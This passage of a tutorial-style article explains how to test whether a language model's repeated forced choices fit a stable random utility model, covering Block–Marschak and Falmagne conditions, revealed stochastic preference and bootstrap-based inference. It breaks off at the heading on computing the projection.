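# Testing whether a language model's choices come from a stable random utility, and what changing context does to the test

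## What does it mean for a model's choices to come from a stable random utility?

Economists and psychologists use random utility models to explain why the same person, or the same sort of person, can choose differently when given the same options again. In these models, the chooser always picks the best available option according to a utility function, which gives every option a score. The function can change from one choice to the next because each one is drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. Researchers now apply this idea to large language models, whose answers also vary.

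*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, compared 144 scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs and gave each pair to a language model ten times. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, stayed at its default of 1.0, so the model could pick one scenario seven times and the other three times. The question format follows *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues showed models two outcomes labelled A and B, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to reply with one letter only. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and pooled the counts, because the order can affect the answer.

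A forced choice is a question like this one, which the model must answer by naming exactly one option. The menu is the set of options offered, and it can hold more than two. The choice frequency of an option is the share of repeated answers that pick it. With enough repeats, this frequency settles near p(x, A), the probability that the model picks option x from menu A. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of that probability.

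### From utilities to rankings

Only the order of the utilities affects a choice. Scores of 10, 3 and 1 lead to the same pick from every menu as scores of 10, 9 and 1. So we can replace the numbers with rankings, which list all the options from best to worst without ties. Three options have six possible rankings, and four have 24.

A random utility model, or RUM, gives each ranking a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The chance of picking x from A is then a plain sum:

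p(x, A) = the total probability of all rankings in which x is the best option in A.

Suppose a shopping assistant has to pick a fitness watch. The shop stocks one watch in black and in grey, plus a rival brand's watch. Here is one possible RUM, with invented numbers (the two missing rankings have probability zero):

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| rival, black, grey | 1/4 |
| rival, grey, black | 1/4 |
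| black, grey, rival | 1/4 |
| grey, black, rival | 1/4 |

With all three watches in stock, the assistant picks the rival half the time and each colour a quarter of the time. If the grey one sells out, black is the best remaining option in the last two rankings, so it gets every choice that would have gone to grey. Its probability rises to a half, and the rival's stays at a half.

### What has to be stable

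That calculation removed the grey watch from the menu but kept the same table of probabilities. "Stable" here means only that the same distribution over rankings applies to every menu. Individual answers can still vary widely. For example, a model that picks uniformly at random from every menu is stable, because a distribution with equal weight on all rankings produces that behaviour.

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still not fit any RUM. For example, no RUM can produce the answers of a model that always picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, because no single ranking contains all three preferences.

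Stability also makes the theory testable. Frequencies from a single menu always fit some RUM. If the answers split 70/20/10, for example, we can put weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on rankings that place the first, second and third options on top, respectively. If the distribution over rankings could change with each menu, we could fit every menu this way, and no data could count against the theory. A stable distribution has to match several menus with one set of weights, which is not always possible. Suppose the rival watch gets 50% of the choices from the full shelf but only 40% once grey has sold out. No single set of weights can produce both shares, because any ranking that puts the rival above both colours also puts it above black alone.

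*Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Revealed Preference Theory*, describes two interpretations of the distribution. In the first, each member of a population has a ranking that never changes, and p(x, A) is the fraction who pick x. A wine seller may know how many customers bought Italian wine, and a cheese seller how many bought French cheese, without anyone knowing whether these were the same people. In the second, a single chooser randomises, and p(x, A) is the probability that this chooser picks x.

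Asking a language model the same question a thousand times is like observing a single chooser whose ranking changes, while asking it to play a thousand different survey respondents is more like observing a population whose members have different rankings. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from choice frequencies which reading is right. A good fit therefore establishes only that the model's choices look as if they came from one stable mixture of rankings, not that the model has a changing ranking inside it.

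### Four hypotheses, from narrow to wide

The narrowest hypothesis is that the model has a single fixed ranking of the options. Every choice probability is then 0 or 1, so one contrary answer is enough to refute the hypothesis. Few people would expect a model running at temperature 1.0 to be this consistent.

Next comes the logit. Each option x has a fixed score v(x), and

p(x, A) = exp(v(x)) / (the sum of exp(v(y)) over every option y in A).

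This is the softmax formula. It is also a RUM, because adding a separate random amount to each score, drawn from the bell-like type I extreme value distribution, and picking the highest total gives the same probabilities. When the gaps between scores are much larger than the noise, the logit is practically a fixed ranking. For menus of two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) fitted a logit to the choices of AI shopping agents in a mock online store. Each product's score depended on its price, rating, number of reviews, position on the page and tags such as "Sponsored", plus a constant for the product itself.

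Under logit, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It holds because dividing the probability of x by that of y cancels the sum in the denominators, leaving exp(v(x) − v(y)), which involves no other option.

In the table above, every pair of watches splits 50/50, so a logit that matches the pairs must give all three watches the same score. It then predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time from the full shelf. The rival's share falls from a half to a third just because the shop has stocked its competitor in a second colour. In the RUM from the table, the rival keeps its half, and the odds of rival to black go from 1:1 to 2:1 when the grey watch is added. This breaks IIA, even though the choices are neither irrational nor unstable.

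The third hypothesis, the independent-noise model, also gives each option a fixed score and separate noise, but the noise can have any shape as long as that shape is the same for every option. With normal (Gaussian) noise, it is the equal-variance Thurstone model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted this version to 12,500 pairwise comparisons, with the noise variance set to 1 for every item. The chance of picking x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2), where μ is the score and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

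Gaussian noise breaks IIA, but only slightly. If one option has score 1 and two others have score 0, the better option wins 76.0% of its pairwise contests and gets 63.4% of the choices from the menu of three. A logit with the same pairwise rate gives it 61.3% of the choices from that menu. Changing the shape of the noise does not change the prediction for the watches. If every pair splits evenly, the three scores are equal, and because the noise affects all three options alike, each is chosen a third of the time.

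When the black watch looks good, the grey one should too, but adding independent noise to each option's utility doesn't produce this correlation. The general RUM, the broadest hypothesis, allows it because it permits any distribution over rankings, including ones where similar options move up or down the ranking together.

The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted falls between these last two. Its noise is Gaussian and separate for each outcome, but each outcome has its own variance as well as its own mean. The model can therefore come close to the watch shares by giving the two colours almost no noise and the rival a great deal. This fails if the rival also comes in two colours, because each brand would then need almost no noise while the other had a great deal.

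It matters which of the four hypotheses a test rejects. If choices break IIA, the logit is wrong, but a stable distribution over rankings may still produce them. If no general RUM fits, none of the four hypotheses holds. Work on language models does not always make this distinction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists IIA among its axioms as "implied by the random utility model". The logit does imply IIA, but RUMs in general do not, as the watches example shows.

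### Why test a language model this way

The same study more usefully treats stable preferences as a restriction to check, since the transformer, the architecture behind these systems, does not guarantee them. A language model produces probabilities for its next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything in the prompt. The menu is part of the prompt, so adding an option changes the input. Nothing obvious forces the new probabilities to fit the same distribution over rankings as the old ones, even if each answer comes from a softmax.

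Much current work assumes that a model's choices come from a stable random utility. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, give this as a reason for running the test on AI systems. They say that survey research, market research and shopping agents often rest on an unstated assumption of strict preferences, even though the answers are random.

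The most direct case is the attempt to measure what models value. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 language models over 500 outcomes. They found that preference cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a) were rarer in larger models, making up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also fitted utilities to seven recent models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out pairwise choices.

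Those are good numbers, but they all come from menus of two options. If an outcome's score changes when a third option is added, the score depends partly on the other options, and it is hard to call it the value that the model places on the outcome. Researchers already disagree about how well such scores generalize. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes one line of work that treats language models as coherent entities with stable values, and another that tests whether those values stay the same when the evaluation setup changes.

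Simulated survey respondents are a more commercial case. In a conjoint study, people repeatedly choose between products with several features, and the analyst infers from their choices how much they value each feature. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) had language models adopt the personas of human respondents and complete such tasks one at a time. In a laptop study that *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reviews, estimates from GPT-3.5 of what storage and memory are worth were 64% to 90% of what people would pay. Companies now sell panels of synthetic respondents, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that one such company, Simile, closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026.

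An estimate of what extra memory is worth is useful only if it also applies to product line-ups that the study didn't show. Applying it to them assumes stability across menus, which closeness to human averages on the original menus doesn't test.

Shopping agents' choices are real purchases, or soon will be. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products at a time and treated the choice frequencies as market shares. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies random utility to agents that buy on a user's behalf, and lists as an open question whether the agents' choices are consistent across models, settings and prompts.

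A seller might want to know how those shares would change if a ninth product were added to the page. Under a logit, the new product takes customers from all eight in proportion to their current shares. Under a general RUM, it may take most of them from the products it resembles. If there is no stable distribution of utilities, there is little reason to trust either forecast, and the seller would have to run the experiment again with nine products.

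The broad question is whether any RUM fits, whatever the shape of the noise. Trying every ranking is feasible only for small sets of options, because even the 18 smartwatches that Chang and colleagues used have more than six quadrillion rankings. Instead of trying every ranking, we can check a set of inequalities on the choice probabilities that every RUM must satisfy (the Block–Marschak polynomials must not be negative). Block and Marschak (1959) introduced these in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, published in a collected volume in 1960. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if the probabilities for every possible menu satisfy the inequalities, some RUM produces them.

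## How do the Block–Marschak and Falmagne conditions work?

The conditions start from the difference between an option's shares in two menus. In the watch shop, black's share rises from a quarter to a half when the grey watch sells out. In a RUM, this increase can only come from the ranking that puts grey first, black second and the rival third. The increase therefore equals the probability of that ranking, which is a quarter in the table.

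The same subtraction for the rival gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which matches the zero probability of the ranking grey, rival, black. In the case that no RUM could fit, where the rival's share falls to 40% when grey sells out, the subtraction would give that ranking a probability of −0.1. Block–Marschak polynomials extend this calculation to any number of options.

### The polynomials and what they measure

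Write X for the full set of options and |A| for the number of options in menu A. For an option x in A, the polynomial is

q(x, A) = the sum of (−1)^(|B| − |A|) × p(x, B) over every menu B that contains all of A.

The sum starts with p(x, A). It subtracts the probability of choosing x from each menu made up of A plus one other option, adds the probability for each menu made up of A plus two others, and keeps alternating up to the full menu X. Although each sum is called a polynomial, it only adds and subtracts probabilities.

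For the full menu there is nothing to subtract, and q(x, X) = p(x, X). If A lacks only one option, then q(x, A) = p(x, A) − p(x, X), as in the shop. If A lacks two options, y and z, then

q(x, A) = p(x, A) − p(x, A+y) − p(x, A+z) + p(x, X),

where A+y is A with y added.

In a RUM, q(x, A) is the probability of drawing a ranking in which every option outside A ranks above x, and x ranks above everything else in A. To see why, take any ranking and let B be the set made up of x and all the options below it. Then x is the best option in A exactly when A lies inside B. Each ranking has only one such B for a given x, so we can sort the rankings by it. Let m(x, B) be the total probability of the rankings sorted under B. Then

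p(x, A) = the sum of m(x, B) over every B that contains A.

We can solve this for m by working down from the full menu. Only B = X contains X, so m(x, X) = p(x, X). When A lacks one option, only A and X contain it, so m(x, A) = p(x, A) − p(x, X). When A lacks y and z, we have to take away m(x, A+y), m(x, A+z) and m(x, X). Written out, that is

p(x, A) − [p(x, A+y) − p(x, X)] − [p(x, A+z) − p(x, X)] − p(x, X),

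which simplifies to the formula above. The plus sign on the last term corrects for double counting, since p(x, A+y) and p(x, A+z) both include the rankings with x at the very top. The same pattern continues for smaller menus, so m and q are equal throughout. Mathematicians call this step Möbius inversion.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so every RUM satisfies q(x, A) ≥ 0 for every menu A and every x in it. Block and Marschak proved that these inequalities are necessary for a RUM.

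Each of n options belongs to 2^(n−1) menus, including the menu that contains only that option. There is one polynomial for each option in each menu, so there are n × 2^(n−1) in total, or 12 for three options, 32 for four and 5,120 for ten.

### A three-option example

Suppose we know the following choice probabilities exactly, with no sampling error.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
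| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| {a, c} | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| {b, c} | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With three options, the polynomial for a pair is the probability of a single ranking, because the one option outside the pair has to come first. For example, q(a, {a, b}) is the probability of the ranking cab (c first, then a, then b).

| Ranking | Polynomial | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | q(b, {b, c}) = 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
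| acb | q(c, {b, c}) = 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bac | q(a, {a, c}) = 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| bca | q(c, {a, c}) = 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cab | q(a, {a, b}) = 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cba | q(b, {a, b}) = 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

The six probabilities add up to one and reproduce the first table. For example, a ranks above b in abc, acb and cab, so the probability of choosing a over b is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Suppose p(a, {a, b}) falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the other menus stay the same. The chooser now picks a less often from {a, b} than from the full menu, where a also competes with c. The polynomial becomes q(a, {a, b}) = 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The ranking cab would need a negative probability, so no RUM produces these choices.

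### Why non-negative polynomials are enough

Falmagne proved the converse, that if the polynomials for every menu are non-negative, some distribution over rankings produces the choices. With three options, we could read that distribution directly from the polynomials. With four, a polynomial can be the total probability of several rankings. For example, q(a, X) is the total for all six rankings that have a on top. The proof has to show that we can always divide these totals among the rankings without a conflict.

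*A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (Fiorini, 2004) treats the probabilities as a flow through a network. Each menu is a junction, with the full menu at the top and the empty menu at the bottom. For each option x in a menu A, a pipe carries the amount q(x, A) from A to the menu left after removing x. Three options give eight junctions and twelve pipes.

A route from top to bottom removes the options one at a time, and the order of removal is a ranking from best to worst. Each ranking has exactly one route. For example, the route through {a, b, c}, {b, c}, {c} and the empty menu removes a, then b, then c, which gives the ranking abc.

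One unit of probability enters at the top, because the choice probabilities in the full menu add up to one. At every junction between top and bottom, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out. In the example, 0.5 arrives at {b, c} along the pipe that removes a. From there, 0.3 leaves along the pipe that removes b and 0.2 along the one that removes c. We can check that this always balances by adding up what leaves {b, c}:

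[p(b, {b, c}) − p(b, X)] + [p(c, {b, c}) − p(c, X)] = 1 − [p(b, X) + p(c, X)] = p(a, X).

The calculation uses only the fact that the shares in each menu add up to one. Turansick (2023), in *On Graphical Methods in Stochastic Choice*, proved more generally that the flows balance at every intermediate junction if and only if the numbers have the same total in every menu. The balance therefore holds for any choice probabilities, including ones that no RUM can produce, and those fail only because some flow is negative. In the altered example, 0.2 still arrives at {a, b}, while −0.05 leaves through one pipe and 0.25 through the other.

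If no flow is negative, we can recover a distribution over rankings as follows:

1. Find a route on which every pipe carries a positive amount. One exists as long as any flow remains, since whatever enters a junction must also leave it.
2. Give the ranking for that route a probability equal to the smallest amount on it.
3. Subtract that amount from every pipe on the route, and start again.

Each subtraction lowers a junction's inflow and outflow by the same amount, so the two stay equal. It also empties at least one pipe, so the procedure must eventually stop. In the original example, the pipes on the route for abc carry 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so abc gets 0.3. The route for acb then has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 left, so acb gets 0.2, and so on until the whole unit has been assigned.

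At the end, each pipe's original flow equals the total probability of the rankings that passed through it. Adding up the flows q(x, B) over every B that contains A gives p(x, A), so these rankings produce the choice probabilities we started with.

The flow picture also shows that some of the inequalities are redundant. The only pipe out of the menu {x} carries q(x, {x}), which must equal the total coming in, so q(x, {x}) is non-negative if the other polynomials are. In *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, McClellon (2015) proves this for any number of options.

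### Regularity is enough for three options but not for four

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. Every RUM satisfies it, so none could fit the rival watch's drop to 40%. With three options, the polynomials for the pairs are the differences p(x, pair) − p(x, X). They are all non-negative exactly when regularity holds, and no other condition needs checking.

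Human choices sometimes break regularity. In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) define the asymmetric dominance effect, also called the attraction effect, as a rise in a target product's share when a decoy appears. The decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the target's competitor. Any such rise makes a Block–Marschak polynomial negative, as the rise in a's share from 0.45 to 0.5 did.

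Other context effects can be compatible with a RUM. In the weaker form of the compromise effect, which McCausland and colleagues also describe, a middle option gains relative to each extreme when both extremes are present. Suppose the middle option takes 60% against each extreme alone, and the full menu splits 50% for the middle and 25% for each extreme. The middle option's share relative to either extreme then rises from 60% to about 67% (50 out of 75). But if the extremes split 50/50 against each other, no option's share goes up when the menu grows, and a RUM fits. To tell whether choices fit a RUM, we therefore have to check which probabilities moved and by how much, not just whether context matters.

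With four options, regularity leaves something out. The polynomial for a in the pair {a, b} now gives the inequality

p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}) − p(a, {a, b, d}) + p(a, {a, b, c, d}) ≥ 0.

There are twelve inequalities of this kind, two for each of the six pairs. Here is an invented set of choices that satisfies regularity and breaks one of them:

- The full menu splits evenly, with 0.25 for each option.
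- {a, b, c} splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, with a ahead.
- {a, b, d} also splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, with a ahead.
- {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} split evenly, as do all six pairs.

Every share is 0.5 in the pairs, between 0.3 and 0.4 in the menus of three, and 0.25 in the full menu, so no share rises when the menu grows. Yet the polynomial is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

We can also find the contradiction without the polynomial. In a RUM, a would be best in {a, b, c} with probability 0.4, in {a, b, d} with probability 0.4, and in both (which means best overall) with probability 0.25. It would then be best in at least one of the two sets with probability 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.55. All of those rankings put a above b, so a would have to win at least 55% of the choices from {a, b}, but it wins only 50%.

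McClellon reports an interpretation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which amounts to a limit on how much a new option can lower the probability of choosing an existing one. Adding c to {a, b} must lower the probability of choosing a at least as much as adding c to {a, b, d} does. When d is already on the menu, it has taken some of a's choices, so a has fewer left to lose. The invented choices violate this limit, because adding c lowers the probability of choosing a by 0.1 when d is absent and by 0.15 when d is present.

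McClellon also shows that choices satisfying regularity, even without the other inequalities, can always be represented by a "capacity", which gives each set of rankings a weight between 0 and 1. A larger set never has less weight than a smaller set inside it, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. In the invented choices, the rankings with a above b can have a weight of 0.5 even though ordinary addition would require 0.55. Requiring the polynomials for smaller menus to be non-negative rules out more and more of this non-additive behaviour. Once all the polynomials are non-negative, an ordinary probability distribution over rankings can represent the choices.

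Since every condition is linear in the choice probabilities, a mixture of choosers who each fit a RUM also fits one. McCausland and colleagues conclude that if the pooled choices of a population violate the conditions, at least one member violates them too. But pooled choices can satisfy the conditions even when a member violates them. If one chooser has a polynomial of −0.05 and another has +0.10 for the same option and menu, their average is +0.025, which hides the violation. The argument also assumes that the same mix of choosers faces every menu, so a language model simulating a panel of survey respondents would have to simulate the same panel, in the same proportions, for every menu.

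### The distribution need not be unique

If choice probabilities satisfy every inequality, at least one distribution over rankings can produce them. With four or more options, there may be many. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, analyses an example that Peter Fishburn published in 1998. Chooser 1 draws the ranking abcd half the time and badc half the time. Chooser 2 draws abdc half the time and bacd half the time. They have no ranking in common, but their choice probabilities are the same for every set of options.

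For both choosers, a and b each get half the choices from any menu that contains both. If a menu contains only one of them, that option gets every choice. The only other menu with at least two options is {c, d}, where c and d each get half. The choosers differ in that chooser 1 prefers c to d whenever it prefers a to b, while chooser 2 prefers d to c whenever it prefers a to b. A single choice from one menu cannot reveal both preferences. The wine seller and the cheese seller in the textbook example have the same problem when they try to work out which customers they share.

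In the flow picture, all the probability passes through the junction {c, d}. Half arrives by removing a then b, and half by removing b then a. Half then leaves by removing c, and half by removing d. The flows don't determine which incoming half goes with which outgoing half. Turansick proved that this is essentially the only source of non-uniqueness. A distribution is unique exactly when no two routes with positive flow come together from different junctions and later separate.

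That cannot happen with three options, so the distribution over their rankings is always unique, as Block and Marschak knew. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. Three options have six rankings, whose probabilities add up to one, which leaves five unknowns. The menus supply five independent numbers: two from the full menu and one from each pair. With four options, there are 23 unknowns but only 17 independent numbers.

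With four or more options, a distribution that gives every ranking some probability is never the only one that fits the data. This matters for noisy choosers, and Turansick credits the point to McClellon. The distributions that fit agree on every Block–Marschak polynomial, and therefore on every choice probability, but they can disagree about how preferences go together, such as whether a model prefers a to b on the same occasions that it prefers c to d.

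Researchers can restore uniqueness by limiting which rankings are possible. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) did this for choices between lotteries by assuming that every ranking follows expected utility, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) examines whether uniqueness survives for wider classes of preferences that allow well-known departures from expected utility. For ordinary options the restriction has to be severe, because the share of all rankings that a uniquely identified model can admit falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows (Turansick 2025, *The limits of identification in discrete choice*).

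### When some menus are missing

Testing Falmagne's conditions requires the choice probabilities for every menu. McCausland and colleagues collected such data from people for 32 sets of five objects, including pizza toppings and travel itineraries. Five objects make 26 menus of two or more, and 40 participants chose from each menu, so one set required 1,040 choices. Ten options would require 1,013 menus, and the 18 smartwatches that Chang and colleagues used would require 262,125.

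Computing the polynomial q(x, A) requires choice data from every menu that contains A. Every polynomial therefore depends on the full menu, and a researcher who never offers it can't compute any of them.

Leaving out the missing terms can produce a false violation. If nobody had recorded the full menu in the invented four-option example, the polynomial for a in {a, b} would lose its last term and become 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3, which looks like a large violation. But if a's share of the full menu were 0.3, the true value would be zero. Full-menu shares of 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.25 each for c and d make all 32 polynomials non-negative, so the ten remaining menus do fit a RUM. Omitting a menu from the data can hide a real violation in this way, but it can't create one, because a RUM that fits all the menus also fits any selection of them.

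So when data are incomplete, we should ask whether we can fill in the missing probabilities so that no polynomial is negative. If we can, Falmagne's theorem supplies a RUM. Conversely, if a RUM fits the observed menus, its predictions for the other menus are one way to fill them in. In the example, the full menu is the missing one, and any RUM that fits the observed menus puts a's share of it between 0.3 and one third.

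*An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) builds a test on this idea by treating the flows as unknowns. The flows must be non-negative, balance at every junction, start with a total of one, and add up to the observed choice probabilities. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can search for a solution without first listing every ranking. Chang and colleagues' faster algorithms use the same extension to the full set of menus.

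Some patterns of missing data don't require filling in the missing probabilities. If the researcher observes every larger menu that contains an observed menu, we can compute the polynomials for all the observed menus directly, and it is enough to check that none is negative. McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, and Reinhard Suck in 2016 established results of this kind. When the data cover only pairs and there are three or more options, we can't compute any of the polynomials, so researchers use other conditions such as the triangle inequalities. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, consider a manageable complete list of conditions for pairs unattainable.

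### A condition that works for any set of menus

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that applies whichever menus we observe, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. Make a list of choices, such as "a from {a, b, c}" and "b from {a, b}", with repeats allowed. Add up their observed probabilities. The axiom requires that

the sum of p(x, A) over the list ≤ the largest number of choices on the list that any single ranking would make.

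Each item on the list is like a ticket that pays 1 if the drawn ranking makes that choice, and whose price is the choice's observed probability. In a RUM, each ticket's price equals its average payout. The price of a bundle of tickets therefore equals the bundle's average payout, which can't exceed its highest possible payout.

In the altered three-option example, the ticket "a from {a, b, c}" costs 0.5 and the ticket "b from {a, b}" costs 0.55, for a total of 1.05. No ranking makes both tickets pay, because a ranking with a on top cannot have b above a. The bundle can therefore pay at most 1, which is less than it costs, so the data break the axiom. The excess of 0.05 is the size of the negative polynomial.

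Showing the four-option violation takes a longer list of choices: a from {a, b, c}, a from {a, b, d}, b from {a, b}, and each of b, c and d from the full menu. The last three have a combined probability of 0.75, so all six sum to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.05. Any single ranking produces at most two of these choices, so under a random utility model the sum can't exceed 2. Without data from the full menu, the last three probabilities are unknown and this contradiction can't be shown.

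It is easy to show that every RUM satisfies the axiom. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) proves the converse, that any data satisfying the axiom fit a RUM, in one paragraph. Treat the observed probabilities as a point in a space with one coordinate for each option in each observed menu. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the RUMs are all the weighted averages of these ranking points. If the data lie outside this set, a flat surface separates them from it. Stoye shows that we can always choose a surface whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. If we buy each ticket in the quantity given by its coefficient, the bundle costs more than it can ever pay, which violates the axiom.

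The axiom is hard to apply because the lists can be any length, and most of them are redundant. Stoye points out that a finite number of essential lists would be enough, but finding them generally takes too much computation. Even checking one list requires finding the ranking with the highest payout, and the number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of options.

Turansick's paper on nonparametric analysis replaces the search over rankings with numbers attached to menus. Each menu A gets a number c(A), and the empty menu gets zero. For every option x in A, removing x must lower the number by at least the bundle's total holding of tickets on x from observed menus inside A. (A negative holding means selling tickets.) When a ranking's route through the network removes x from A, exactly those tickets pay out. The drops along the route add up to c(X), so the bundle pays at most c(X)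 under any ranking. The data fit a RUM if and only if no bundle costs more than a cap c(X) found this way.

Data can also have a different kind of gap, where we know which menus people faced but not how often they picked certain options. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2025) gives the example of a city that knows its bus and train ridership but can't tell drivers from walkers. The paper shows that non-negative polynomials for the observed options then don't guarantee that a RUM fits the data. The data must also satisfy inequalities that add and subtract several polynomials, which keep the flows balanced across the unobserved options.

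Analysts often avoid the problem by merging the hidden options into a single "outside option", but Kono and colleagues show that this can hide a violation of random utility. In their example, a and b are visible and c and d are hidden. When c is the only hidden option on a menu, we can calculate its share by subtracting the shares of the visible options from one. It gets one third of the choices from {a, c} and one half from {a, b, c}. Adding b raises the share of c, so no RUM fits. Merging c and d leaves only the menus that offer both or neither, and a RUM fits the choices on those menus perfectly.

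## How is the test run on sampled answers, and what can it detect?

The examples so far used exact choice probabilities. Sampled answers give only frequencies, which can violate an inequality that the true probabilities satisfy. Suppose a model picks a from {a, b} with probability 0.55 and from {a, b, c} with probability 0.50, which satisfies regularity. With 20 answers per menu, a's observed share will be higher with c on the menu about one time in three. With 2,000 answers per menu, that happens less than one time in a thousand.

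Extra answers help much less with polynomials that have many terms. With ten options and a chooser that picks uniformly at random, the polynomial for one option in a pair combines that option's shares in 256 menus, and its true value is 1/90. Even with 2,000 answers per menu, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so it is negative 47% of the time. On average, 42 of the 90 such estimates would be negative, even though the chooser fits a RUM exactly.

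So to test a RUM, we need to measure how far the frequencies as a whole lie from anything a RUM could produce, and whether sampling error could explain the gap, instead of counting negative polynomials. Kitamura and Stoye developed such a test in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) and applied it to British household spending. The estimated frequencies did not fit any population of rational consumers, but the gap was not statistically significant.

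### From frequencies to a distance

We first compute each option's share in each observed menu. As in Stoye's proof, we treat these shares as a point and the RUMs as a set in the same space.

The next step is to project the frequencies onto that set. This means finding the RUM whose probabilities minimise

the sum of (observed frequency − RUM probability)² over every option in every observed menu.

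The square root of this minimum is the distance to the RUM set.

In the altered three-option example, a got 45% of the choices from {a, b} but 50% from the full menu. In the closest RUM, both shares are about 47.1%, and b and c divide what a loses in the full menu. The squared changes add up to about 0.0021, so the distance is about 0.046. The polynomial that was −0.05 is exactly zero at the closest point, since frequencies outside the set that RUMs can produce always project onto its boundary.

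If the frequencies fit a RUM, the distance is zero and the test cannot reject. Otherwise, we have to decide whether chance could explain the distance. Kitamura and Stoye's test statistic is the squared distance multiplied by the total number of answers. In the example, the statistic would be 0.17 with 20 answers for each of the four menus, and 17 with 2,000 for each. To judge either value, we need to know what sampling error alone tends to produce.

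### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

The usual way to estimate the sampling error is the bootstrap. For each menu, a computer randomly draws a new set of answers from the recorded ones, with replacement, and recalculates the frequencies, repeating this thousands of times. The resampled frequencies vary around the observed ones roughly as the observed frequencies would vary around the unknown true probabilities.

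The standard bootstrap works for the frequencies but not for the distance. In *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, Fang and Santos (2014) proved that when estimates are normally distributed in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at the true value. One of their examples is the absolute value of a mean, which has a kink at zero. The distance to the RUM set also has a kink, because it is zero inside the set and starts to rise at the boundary.

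A chooser is on the boundary whenever one of its polynomials is exactly zero. This happens in ordinary cases, such as the watch example, where the shopping assistant is on the boundary because it never draws the ranking grey, rival, black.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that 100 inequalities hold with exact equality and their estimates have independent errors of the same size. About half of the inequalities will look violated, and the distance will be about 7 standard errors. The bootstrap adds more noise to these already noisy estimates, so the resampled distances are about 10, a typical increase of 3. A test that compares the observed 7 with increases of about 3 will reject nearly every time, even though the chooser fits a RUM.

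Kitamura and Stoye fix this by changing the bootstrap's starting point. They shrink the set slightly by requiring every permitted pattern of choices (here, every ranking) to have at least a small weight. They then project the observed frequencies onto the smaller set, add the bootstrap errors to that point, and measure distances to the smaller set. This turns inequalities that the sample only just satisfies into exact equalities, in case they are equalities for the true choice probabilities. The required weight falls towards zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error.

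The numerical delta method, which Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, developed for functions with kinks, leaves the set alone and enlarges the errors instead. Applied to the distance, it works as follows:

1. Take one bootstrap error, multiply it by a factor M that is larger than one, and add it to the observed frequencies.
2. Project the result onto the RUM set and measure its distance.
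3. Subtract the original distance and divide by M.
4. Repeat for thousands of bootstrap errors. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original distance.

The enlarged errors far exceed the noise already in the frequencies, so this noise no longer distorts the comparison much. M has to grow with the sample, but slowly enough that the enlarged errors still shrink. Chang and colleagues set M to the sixth root of the sample size, which is 10 for a million answers. In the case with 100 tight inequalities, an M of 10 raises the typical result from 3 to about 6.4, and larger values of M bring it closer to the correct value of 7.

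Hong and Li proved that the method gives reliable one-sided tests for a class of functions that includes distances to convex sets, even when the true value is close to a kink in the function. The method is also convenient because it repeats the same projection computation throughout, though it may need 10,000 repetitions.

### Computing the projection

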